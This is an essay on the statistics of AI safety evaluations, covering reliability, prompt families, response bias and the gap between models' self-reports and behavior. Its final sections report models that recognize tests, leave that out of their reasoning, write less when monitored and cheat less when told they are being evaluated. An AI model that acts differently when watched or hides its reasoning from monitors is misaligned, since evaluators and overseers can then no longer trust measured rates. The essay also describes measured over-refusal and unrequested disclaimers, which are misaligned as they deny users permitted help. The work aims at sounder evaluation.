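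Waldman (2023), in *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology*, proposes additional criteria, such as whether the loadings are large and consistent and whether the factors relate to relevant outside variables. Evaluators of AI models often know the prompt families in advance, for example when a tool generated 25 versions of each scenario, so they don't have to infer the families from the correlations.

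An evaluator who knows the families can even estimate both omegas without fitting a bifactor model:

1. Put half of the families in one set and half in the other, and correlate the two sets' scores across language models.
2. Convert this correlation, r, into an estimate for the whole suite with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). The result estimates omega hierarchical.
3. Divide the suite again, this time putting half of each family's versions in each set, and repeat the calculation. The result estimates omega total.

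In the invented suite, the first correlation would be 0.87, giving an omega hierarchical of 0.93, and the second would be 0.988, giving an omega total of 0.994. With only four families, the first would fall to 0.42, while the second would be above 0.99. A large gap between the two correlations is a direct sign that the suite's consistency comes from its families.

### Can families be unrelated except through the general factor?

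The bifactor model also assumes that family factors are uncorrelated. This assumption lets researchers divide the variance into separate shares, but it is often unrealistic. Hardy and colleagues doubt that it holds for human abilities, and in the safety benchmarks, refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65.

In the invented suite, suppose that 20 of the 40 families ask the model to judge someone's work, such as a poem or a business plan. A readiness to overpraise might explain 5% of the variance in those prompts, leaving 22% for their family factors. Because 500 prompts share this tendency, even 5% adds 12,500 to the variance of the total, and omega hierarchical falls from 0.93 to 0.84. A bifactor model with only family factors would attribute part of that added variance to general sycophancy and so overstate how general the score is.

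Letting all the family factors correlate is a poor remedy, because the more flexible structure predicted answers on the leaderboard so badly. It is better to add a factor for a specific overlap that the evaluator has reason to expect, such as overpraise. The split by family can also test for this overlap. If the evaluator puts the 20 families about people's work in one half and the remaining 20 in the other, a lower correlation between the halves than in a random split would indicate that the work families share something besides general sycophancy. Neither method can detect an influence common to every family, such as a preference for the first answer option, and Q3 can't either.

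### Is a general factor a cause or a goal?

A general factor summarizes correlations, and many mechanisms can produce the same correlations. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle criticizes psychologists' tendency to treat such factors as real without considering alternative models. On the capability leaderboard, the general factor rose strongly with parameter count, but size presumably helps with different tasks in different ways.

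This is a serious objection to the claim that a model has a single inner drive to please people, or that it pursues approval as a goal. But a disposition can have more than one cause. It requires that behavior in some prompt families predict behavior in others, and omega hierarchical is directly relevant to whether it does, provided the new families are similar in kind to those tested.

The factor also describes differences between models, so we can't infer from it what happens inside any one of them. Two models could have the same level of general sycophancy for different reasons. One may have learned that users reward praise, while the other rarely notices mistakes. Both would probably flatter users in new scenarios, but training them to spot errors might make the second more honest and leave the first as sycophantic as before.

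## One model or many: what the sample is a sample of

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, but a safety claim usually concerns a single model. A developer about to release a model wants to know how often that model will flatter its users, regardless of how other models behave. Psychologists seldom face this mismatch because they mostly want to compare people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes psychological tests as measures of individual differences, with raw scores that are interpreted by comparison with a norm group.

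Omega hierarchical can be misleading about the error in a single model's score, because it also depends on how much the tested models differ. If new training methods halved the standard deviation of general sycophancy across models, the invented suite's value would fall from 0.93 to 0.77, even though the error in each model's score would not change.

### What varies in the data

Evaluators can give many models the same prompts, give one model a sample of prompts, or give one model the same prompt many times. The spread in the results has a different source in each case.

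| Design | What varies | What the evaluator can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, fixed prompts | Models | How well the prompts separate models, and which prompts go together | Any model's rate on new scenarios |
| One model, sampled prompts | Prompts | The model's rate on prompts of that kind, with a standard error | How the model compares with others |
| One model, one prompt repeated | Random choices in generating an answer | The model's rate on that prompt | Its rate on any other prompt |

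Many studies mix these designs, and their conclusions can depend on which source of variation the analysis uses. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, each with two defensible options, and collected 30 or 50 answers per scenario from each model at temperature zero. Each model gave 6,338 to 11,200 answers in total, but the repeats agreed so often that these were equivalent to a median of only 227 independent answers, or about one per scenario.

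They also compared 11 models' answers in English and Russian, using 22 statistical tests. After a correction for multiple testing, 11 differences were significant when they counted every answer separately, but none were when they counted each scenario once. The first analysis can show that a model answers these particular scenarios differently in Russian, but only the second can support a claim about other scenarios.

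Repeating one prompt can even make a model look perfectly reliable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) includes a simulation of a judge model whose scores depend on the wording of its instructions but never vary for a given wording. Reliability is 1.000 when one wording is repeated but averages 0.865 when three wordings are used, because repeating one wording leaves out the error that comes from changes in wording.

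The choice of unit also affects what a reported rate means. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2 a set of 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. Anthropic reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users see individual responses, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. If each of the four prompts produced at least one such response, the rate could be from 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses.

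### Local dependence with only one model

When an evaluator tests a single model, the disposition is the same for every result, so it doesn't explain any correlation between results. Within-family correlation therefore plays the same role as local dependence in a comparison of many models.

But the two correlations can differ in size. If almost every model flatters the user on the weak-poem prompts, the prompts' low estimated difficulties explain the agreement, and the residuals can be uncorrelated. The 25 results for a single model still agree, and they provide little evidence about how it behaves in other scenarios.

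In the invented suite, the variance is 0.027 between families and 0.063 within them. Suppose that 0.015 of the between-family variance is common to all models, because some scenarios elicit the behavior from every model more often than others do, and the remaining 0.012 is specific to the model under test. If none of the within-family variance is common to all models, a Q3 analysis would give a within-family correlation of about 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.063) = 0.16 instead of 0.3. An evaluator who used 0.16 in the design-effect formula would report a standard error of 0.021 for the model's rate. The correct figure would still be 0.027, because the evaluator has sampled only 40 scenarios, and all the variance between them adds to the error whether or not other models share it. A low Q3 is therefore weaker reassurance about one model's rate than about a comparison between models.

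### Facets and the universe of situations

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, makes the calculation depend on the intended claim. The researcher first names the object of measurement, such as a student or a language model. Facets are the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the questions, the raters or the wording. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger universe of conditions, and fixed if the claim concerns only those in the study.

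*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the tasks and raters in a writing exam as random facets because other tasks and raters could have taken their place. It treats the two types of task as fixed because every version of the exam would include both.

A generalizability study first estimates how much variance comes from each facet and from combinations of facets. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a decision study to determine whether audits of language models' brand recommendations need more repeats, more models or both.

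For one model's sycophancy rate, the relevant facets are the families, the versions within each family and the repeated answers to each version. With K families, m versions per family and r answers per version, the variance of the average is

σ²family / K + σ²version / (Km) + σ²answer / (Kmr).

If a facet is fixed, its term disappears.

### One suite, three standard errors

Suppose the invented suite's within-family variance of 0.063 consists of 0.054 between versions and 0.009 between repeated answers to the same version. The 1,000 answers then support three different intervals around the observed rate of 10%.

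| The claim concerns the model's rate on | Random facets | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | Answers | 0.003 | 9.4%–10.6% |
| New versions of these 40 scenarios | Answers and versions | 0.008 | 8.4%–11.6% |
| New scenarios of the same kind | Answers, versions and families | 0.027 | 4.7%–15.3% |

All of these intervals are valid, but they support different claims. A developer measuring how often a model flatters users on a fixed regression test can use the narrowest one. A system card that describes the model as "rarely sycophantic" makes a claim about new scenarios, which requires an interval at least as wide as the widest one.

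An evaluator with one answer per prompt can't calculate the first row, because they can't separate differences between versions from differences between repeats. A few repeats solve that problem, but even many repeats barely change the last row. Ten answers per prompt, or 10,000 in all, would reduce the standard error for new scenarios only from 0.0272 to 0.0270, whereas spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 families of five would reduce it to 0.014. Real data show the same pattern. In an analysis by Żatuchin, cited by Didenko and colleagues, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, only from 0.347 to 0.365.

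*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies decision studies to evaluations that a language model scores. It treats items, prompt wordings and repeats as random but the model and temperature as fixed. This suits a claim about one model, but according to the paper, its recommendations depend on the prompts and judges in the pilot study.

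### When a few conditions stand for many

Treating a facet as random doesn't make its conditions a good sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three ways of prompting a model, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as samples from a broader universe of prompting strategies. Even if the three were a random draw, they would be too few to estimate reliably how much strategies vary. With three draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it.

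In *GYROval*, it matters a great deal whether roles are treated as fixed or random. Averaged over the models, the share of answers on the more secular or emancipative side was 67% when the model advised someone, 57% when it acted as an agent, 62% when it chose on a person's behalf and 80% when it judged someone else's behavior. The differences between roles add nothing to the standard error of the overall average if a claim concerns exactly these four roles in equal proportion, but they add about 4.8 percentage points if the four stand for every role a model might have. In that second case, a 95% interval would extend about 15 percentage points to either side of the average because there are so few roles. Some of the variation comes from the scenarios, which were different for each role.

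The roles also affected some models much more than others. On the emancipative scale, the gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring roles was 7 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and 46 for GigaChat 2 Max. An average over roles describes DeepSeek's answers on that scale fairly well, but it hides how much GigaChat's answers vary by role, which an evaluator would want to know.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a similar problem with safety scores. A scaffold is software around a model that organizes its work, for example by dividing a task into parts. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored evaluations in total. On the same questions, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

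Gringras treated models, scaffolds and benchmarks as random and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The composite could therefore be anything from useless to very good at separating models. This is strong evidence against relying on the composite in a deployment decision, but it doesn't show that any one model's score in one scaffold is imprecise. Gringras recommends testing every configuration separately, which in generalizability theory means treating the configuration as fixed and making a narrower claim.

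### Related models as repeated respondents

When a study compares many models, the models may be as closely related as the prompts in a family, a problem Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. Many entries on the leaderboard they studied are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, merges of several models, or compressed versions. Counting these entries as independent overstates precision and biases the estimated factors toward whatever distinguishes the largest model families.

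Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in leaderboard scores came from different sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor who submitted the model for about 9%, and the architecture for about 4%. These estimates, together with those for interactions between the sources, imply that the scores of two models from the same contributor have a correlation of about 0.22 on a given benchmark, or about 0.44 if the models also share an architecture. If 4,000 models formed 200 groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.44 within each group, their average score would be only as precise as the average of about 430 unrelated models. The real groups are less uniform, and Hardy and colleagues warn that the contributor category also reflects differences in documentation and training data.

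Small panels of models are more fragile. Didenko and colleagues found that two entries in their panel, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios that both could answer, so the panel really had 19 members. They also warn that when models are the clusters, a panel of 11 to 20 is too small for the usual tests. At that size, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to have about 50 clusters. Adding models would not fully solve the problem, because nobody draws language models at random from a well-defined population.

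Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17 models. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, which they took to confirm the relationship found in people. If the 17 models were unrelated, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about 0 to 0.78. But twelve of them belong to the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so the evidence is even weaker.

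These problems affect claims about language models in general, or about how traits relate across models, but not the clustered standard error of one model's rate, which comes from that model's results on a sample of prompts.

### Individual or population

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is a single respondent whose answers vary a little or a population, with each answer coming from a different member.

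One argument for treating a language model as a population of characters comes from how it is trained. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) argues that a model's responses reflect many characters from its training data. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related account in which early training teaches a model a distribution over personas and later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant". Researchers can bring out other characters by describing them in the prompt. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used such descriptions to get varied answers from each model, which made it possible to apply the usual statistics for reliability and validity.

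One argument for treating a model as an individual is that its answers are consistent. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were reproducible enough to identify which model gave them. Sühr and colleagues found too little variation without personas to run a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. If each answer came from a different member of a diverse population, the answers should vary more.

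Personas restore the variation, but the researcher chooses which personas to include. Jung and colleagues therefore treated each model as an individual and left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha, because they saw no clear way to construct a sample of language models. Sühr and colleagues did use personas, collecting 100 completed questionnaires for each setup, and the answers lacked the five separate personality factors found in people. This is evidence against interpreting the scores as human personality traits, but it doesn't settle whether a model is one respondent or many, since a population of characters could have a different structure from a population of people.

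*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether personas could be the individuals, since they have coherent sets of values and traits. It also raises the objection that a person can survive a change of personality, and that two people can have similar personalities. An evaluator can calculate a standard error without resolving whether personas are individuals. The evaluator can treat the persona as another facet, fixed if the claim concerns only the default assistant and random if it covers the characters that users might ask for.

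Personas still cannot replace unrelated respondents. Running the invented suite with 20 personas would produce 20,000 answers, but all of them would come from one model and the same 40 scenarios. To the extent that a scenario affects every persona alike, the extra answers would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 40 scenarios.

### Do the prompts represent real use?

A standard error that treats families as random accounts for uncertainty about new families of the kind the evaluator sampled, but not about whether those families resemble the situations in which people use the model. Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public data set of chatbot conversations. By a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A measure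 based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

The comparison shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, as expected of collections of harmful requests. Real queries also cover so many topics that two of them might be just as dissimilar to each other. Kaur acknowledges a more important limit, which is that the real queries come from ordinary use rather than from attacks. A benchmark could differ greatly from these queries and still resemble what attackers write, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether benchmarks resemble them.

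More prompts from the same source cannot close such a gap. In Kaur's extreme example, a model causes harm only in situations that are very rare in the test but make up almost all of its real use. The model could get nearly perfect test results and still cause harm almost every time someone used it. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a reason to believe that behavior on the test prompts carries over to real use.

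Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a short list of options. Evaluators then use the answers to draw conclusions about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. This inference requires the answers to generalize both to other situations and to a model inside a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that evaluators lack a good reason to make it.

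Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four differences that make the second step doubtful:

- **Inputs:** An agent may have to find the important fact among emails, files and chat messages, while a questionnaire states it outright.
- **Outputs:** An agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless, instead of choosing from a list.
- **Interaction:** An agent receives feedback and adjusts its behavior over many steps.
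- **Processing:** A scaffold can add memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

They also cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They concede that their arguments and evidence are preliminary, and that it is an open empirical question whether answers generalize to agents.

Gringras's results are partly reassuring on this point. Averaged over models and benchmarks, two of the three scaffolds lowered safety scores by only 0.8 percentage points. But Gringras ran benchmark questions through the scaffolds, so the models did not have to search through emails or take a long series of actions. The experiment tests the effect of the scaffold much better than the effect of an agent's working environment.

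A mismatch can also appear without agents. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on the sexism questionnaire with the gendered language in reference letters they wrote, and their scores on the racism questionnaire with the neighborhoods they recommended to Black and white users. In both cases, models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the practical task. These negative correlations may not hold more widely, because the study used only one task per trait and few unrelated models, but they are still a reason to check a questionnaire against behavior before relying on it.

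The same applies to the invented suite, in which every prompt is a short chat. Its widest interval, from 4.7% to 15.3%, covers only new chats of the same kind. An evaluator would have to sample week-long work as an agent to learn how often the model misleads a user to please them during that kind of work.

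## Causes of agreement that run through the whole suite

All 1,000 prompts in the invented suite, whatever their family, are short chats. One judge model may score every answer, and the model under test may recognize every prompt as a test. These are method factors, sources of shared variation that come from a test's format, administration or scoring rather than from the trait. An evaluator can reduce the effect of one family's quirks by writing more families, but new families with the same format and judge will have the same method factors.

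### A ceiling that new families cannot raise

The calculations so far treated results from different families as unrelated once the model's disposition is fixed. Suppose instead that the variance left after accounting for the trait is 5% shared by all prompts, 25% shared within families and 70% unique to each prompt. Two results from the same family still have a correlation of 0.3, but two from different families now have a correlation of 0.05. If one result has variance σ², the suite's average has variance

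σ²(0.05 + 0.25/40 + 0.70/1,000) ≈ 0.057σ².

The suite therefore provides about as much information as 18 independent prompts, although it contains 122. Writing more families shrinks the contributions of the 0.25 and 0.70 terms, but the 0.05 term stays the same, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20.

| Families of 25 | Effective prompts, no suite-wide cause | Effective prompts, 5% shared by all |
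|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 122 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 305 | 18.9 |
| 400 | 1,220 | 19.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 |

With σ² = 0.09, as before, the shared part has a variance of 0.0045 and a standard deviation of 0.067. Among models with the same disposition, the method factor typically moves the measured rate up or down by about 7 percentage points, which is a large error when the rate is 10%. The full standard error is 0.072, compared with 0.027 when only the families mattered.

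### No cluster to find

For a single model, this error is a constant shift. If a habit raises the model's rate by 7 points on every kind of prompt, its 1,000 results look exactly like those of a slightly more sycophantic model. The clustered standard error cannot include the shift, because the calculation subtracts the overall average, which already contains the shift, from every score. In this suite, the clustered standard error would be about 0.025, roughly a third of the true standard error. An evaluator can learn how large the omitted error is only from other models or from an experiment that changes the suspected cause.

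Results from many models alone would not separate sycophancy from a cause that affects the whole suite, because a bifactor model would include both in the general factor. Adding such a cause would raise omega hierarchical from 0.93 to 0.96, even though sycophancy would then explain only 66% of the variance in total scores.

Method factors can also distort comparisons between models. Pairing two models' scores prompt by prompt cancels a factor that shifts both equally. But if one model tends to choose the first option and the other the last, the difference between their scores includes the effects of both tendencies.

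### Forward- and reverse-keyed questions

Response bias, one kind of method factor, is a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or to pick one labeled option, whatever the question asks. To detect it, questionnaire designers include both forward-keyed questions, where a high answer indicates a high level of the trait, and reverse-keyed questions, where a high answer indicates a low level. In a measure of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

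Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this design into a test of what makes language models differ. In their measurement model, a respondent with trait level θ and response bias b gives these average answers on a scale with midpoint m:

- Forward-keyed questions: θ + b
- Reverse-keyed questions: 2m − θ + b

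On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. An anxious respondent with θ = 4 and no bias would average 4 on the forward questions and 2 on the reverse ones. A respondent with θ = 3 and a bias of 1 would average 4 on both. The trait level is the midpoint plus half of the forward average minus the reverse average, and the bias is half the sum of the two averages, minus the midpoint.

The same logic applies to a whole group of respondents. Let the trait have variance σ²θ across respondents and the bias have variance σ²b, and assume that the two are independent and that each average covers enough questions for random noise to be negligible. Both averages then have variance σ²θ + σ²b. The trait pushes them in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so their covariance is σ²b − σ²θ. Their correlation is

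ρ = (σ²b − σ²θ) / (σ²b + σ²θ),

and rearranging this gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

σ²b / (σ²θ + σ²b) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of 1 means that they differ only in bias.

### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models on 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-question personality inventory that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks and came from a study of 1,507 people. The models received each question in a fresh conversation, at temperature zero.

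| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, language models | Forward–reverse correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% for models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% for people. Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% between people. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every question, but the correlations stayed between 0.55 and 0.74 without them. Language models often misread negations, but leaving out the reverse-keyed questions that contained one also changed the results little.

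The share compares two spreads, so it can be high because biases are large or because models barely differ in the trait, and both seem to be true here. The models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint of the scale, while their biases varied widely in both directions. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias matched that of the median person. Among the open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), bias fell only slightly with size, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

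These results are strong evidence against ranking models by such scores, but weaker evidence about any one model, because an evaluator can estimate that model's bias directly from its forward and reverse answers.

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Suppose answers depend only on bias and any two raw answers have correlation c. Scoring flips the reverse-keyed answers, which changes the correlation to −c for pairs with opposite keying and leaves it at c for the rest. If a share p of the questions is reverse-keyed, the average correlation is about c(1 − 2p)², which is c when no questions are reversed, a quarter of c when a quarter are, and zero when half are.

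The data follow this pattern closely. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed questions, the average correlation between models' answers was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed questions correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between answers. For people, this correlation was −0.41, and their answers to balanced instruments still agreed with one another. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten prompting conditions, and the correlation for models stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

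### What balanced keying can and cannot remove

The invented suite could use the same design. If a user writes, "I'm sure the Battle of Waterloo was in 1816. Was it?", the sycophantic answer is yes. If the user writes, "I'm sure the Battle of Waterloo wasn't in 1815. Was it?", the sycophantic answer is no. A model with a habit of saying yes looks more sycophantic than it is on the first type of prompt and more honest than it is on the second.

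If that habit caused the whole 5% shared variance, a suite with equal numbers of both types would cancel that variance in the average and be worth about 144 independent prompts instead of 18. Reversing only a quarter of the prompts would leave a quarter of the shared variance in the average, making the suite worth about 51.

Balanced keying works only against influences that depend on the form of the answer. A model that gives whichever answer sounds better will deny that it worries and also claim to stay calm. Its averages on the two sets of items then move in opposite directions, as they would if the model had low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues accept this limit and count the pull of social approval as part of the trait. The difference between that pull and low neuroticism matters a great deal to an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

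### Consistent self-reports and different behavior

Human personality questions may suit language models badly. "I like to go to parties", for example, has no clear meaning for a chatbot. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) ruled out that explanation by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. For 240 of the items, models rated statements about themselves, about half of them reverse-keyed, and for the other 60 they chose among four responses to a scenario.

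Contreras asked 25 models from 17 developers every question 30 times. The self-ratings formed five factors, measured by the 100 statements that Contreras kept. The instrument was excellent by the usual standards. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the factors reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras split the data in half.

To compare the self-reports with behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. Three judge models rated all the answers, and a group of 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

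| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge ratings | Human and judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
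| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain so low a correlation, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible with that much noise. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, since people and judges largely agreed about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed some agreement, and its interval, from −0.18 to 0.70, includes zero.

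A habit of agreeing with statements is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements differed little within each factor. This reasoning doesn't cover boldness and verbosity, because too few of their reverse-keyed statements survived the selection. Contreras suggests that training gives models a coherent way of describing themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match it. If so, the 100 answers agree because they all draw on the same self-description, and asking 1,000 such questions would measure that self-description more precisely but provide no more evidence about behavior.

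The study is limited because it used only four requests for each factor and some of its 25 models are closely related. A larger set of requests might reveal a moderate correlation for some factors, but it would be surprising if the correlations were close to what an alpha of 0.93 leads readers to expect.

### From questionnaires to behavioral scenarios

Evaluators of sycophancy or deception put a model in a situation and score what it does. They rarely ask it to rate itself, so findings about questionnaires may not apply to their tests.

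Meyer and colleagues argue that behavioral tasks are "no refuge". In these tasks, as in the questionnaires, apparent consistency depended on keying. In one type of task, for example, a model chooses between two lotteries labeled A and B. If B is the riskier lottery in one problem and A is riskier in the next, a model that always chooses B reveals nothing about its attitude to risk.

The evidence from tasks is thin, however, since only three of the 29 instruments were behavioral tasks. In one of them, the problems keyed one way all involved gains and those keyed the other way all involved losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, and a model that did the same would appear in this analysis to have a response bias.

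The results probably apply to scenarios that end in a choice between labeled options, which include a large part of safety testing, such as the questions in Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset. An open conversation has no option A, so this bias has less opportunity to affect the answers. Contreras's data are mildly encouraging here. People and judge models rated open-ended answers independently, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51, which suggests that models differ in ways that show in their conduct.

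Changing the format of the prompts can completely change how models rank. In Contreras's study, self-ratings and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendency put the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one type of instrument than between self-reports and tasks. An evaluator who uses several formats can therefore detect part of the format's effect as differences between groups of prompts. If the whole suite uses one format, that effect is included in the average and can't be separated from it.

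### Voicing suspicion and acting on it

In behavioral scenarios, another possible common cause is that the model realizes it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would with real users, every family can show the same improvement. Balanced keying would not expose this, because the model would choose the safer answer however the question was keyed.

The evidence is easier to interpret if we distinguish between recognizing an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends. A model can say it suspects an evaluation and still behave as usual, or it can change its behavior without mentioning the suspicion.

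Models now commonly voice suspicion that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on those findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

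A figure of 96% means the suspicion was present in nearly every run, as a suite-wide cause would be. But the model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't measure whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

Counts of voiced suspicion can also understate how often a model recognizes a test. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. The model could still infer from cues in a prompt that it was being evaluated, nearly as well as the original model could. A fall in voiced suspicion is therefore poor evidence that models recognize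 tests less often.

Anthropic examines models' internal activity to try to measure when they recognize a test without saying so. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of the direction or size of the effect on behavior, and readers need both to correct a measured rate.

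### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

The most direct test is to alter what the model believes and compare its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

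This is good evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test changes its behavior, at least in this one environment. The small change in Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Either the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, or it had already recognized the environment as a test and the line added no new information.

The same post illustrates how such a cause could affect a whole suite. In most environments of a benchmark built from similar temptations, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. However, Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and one programming task can't establish a rate. But if Fable 5.2 recognized the tempting environments as tests, their agreement would be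 much weaker evidence of honesty than agreement among the same number of independent tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes other experiments, which have produced conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced awareness had little causal effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated.

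These studies used different models and measured different behaviors, so all three could be right. Editing a model's written reasoning also tests only the effect of the model saying it is being tested. The model may still recognize the test after researchers delete the sentence where it said so, in which case the deletion may change nothing even if recognition affects its behavior. In another study covered by the same summary, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer without voicing any awareness of being tested.

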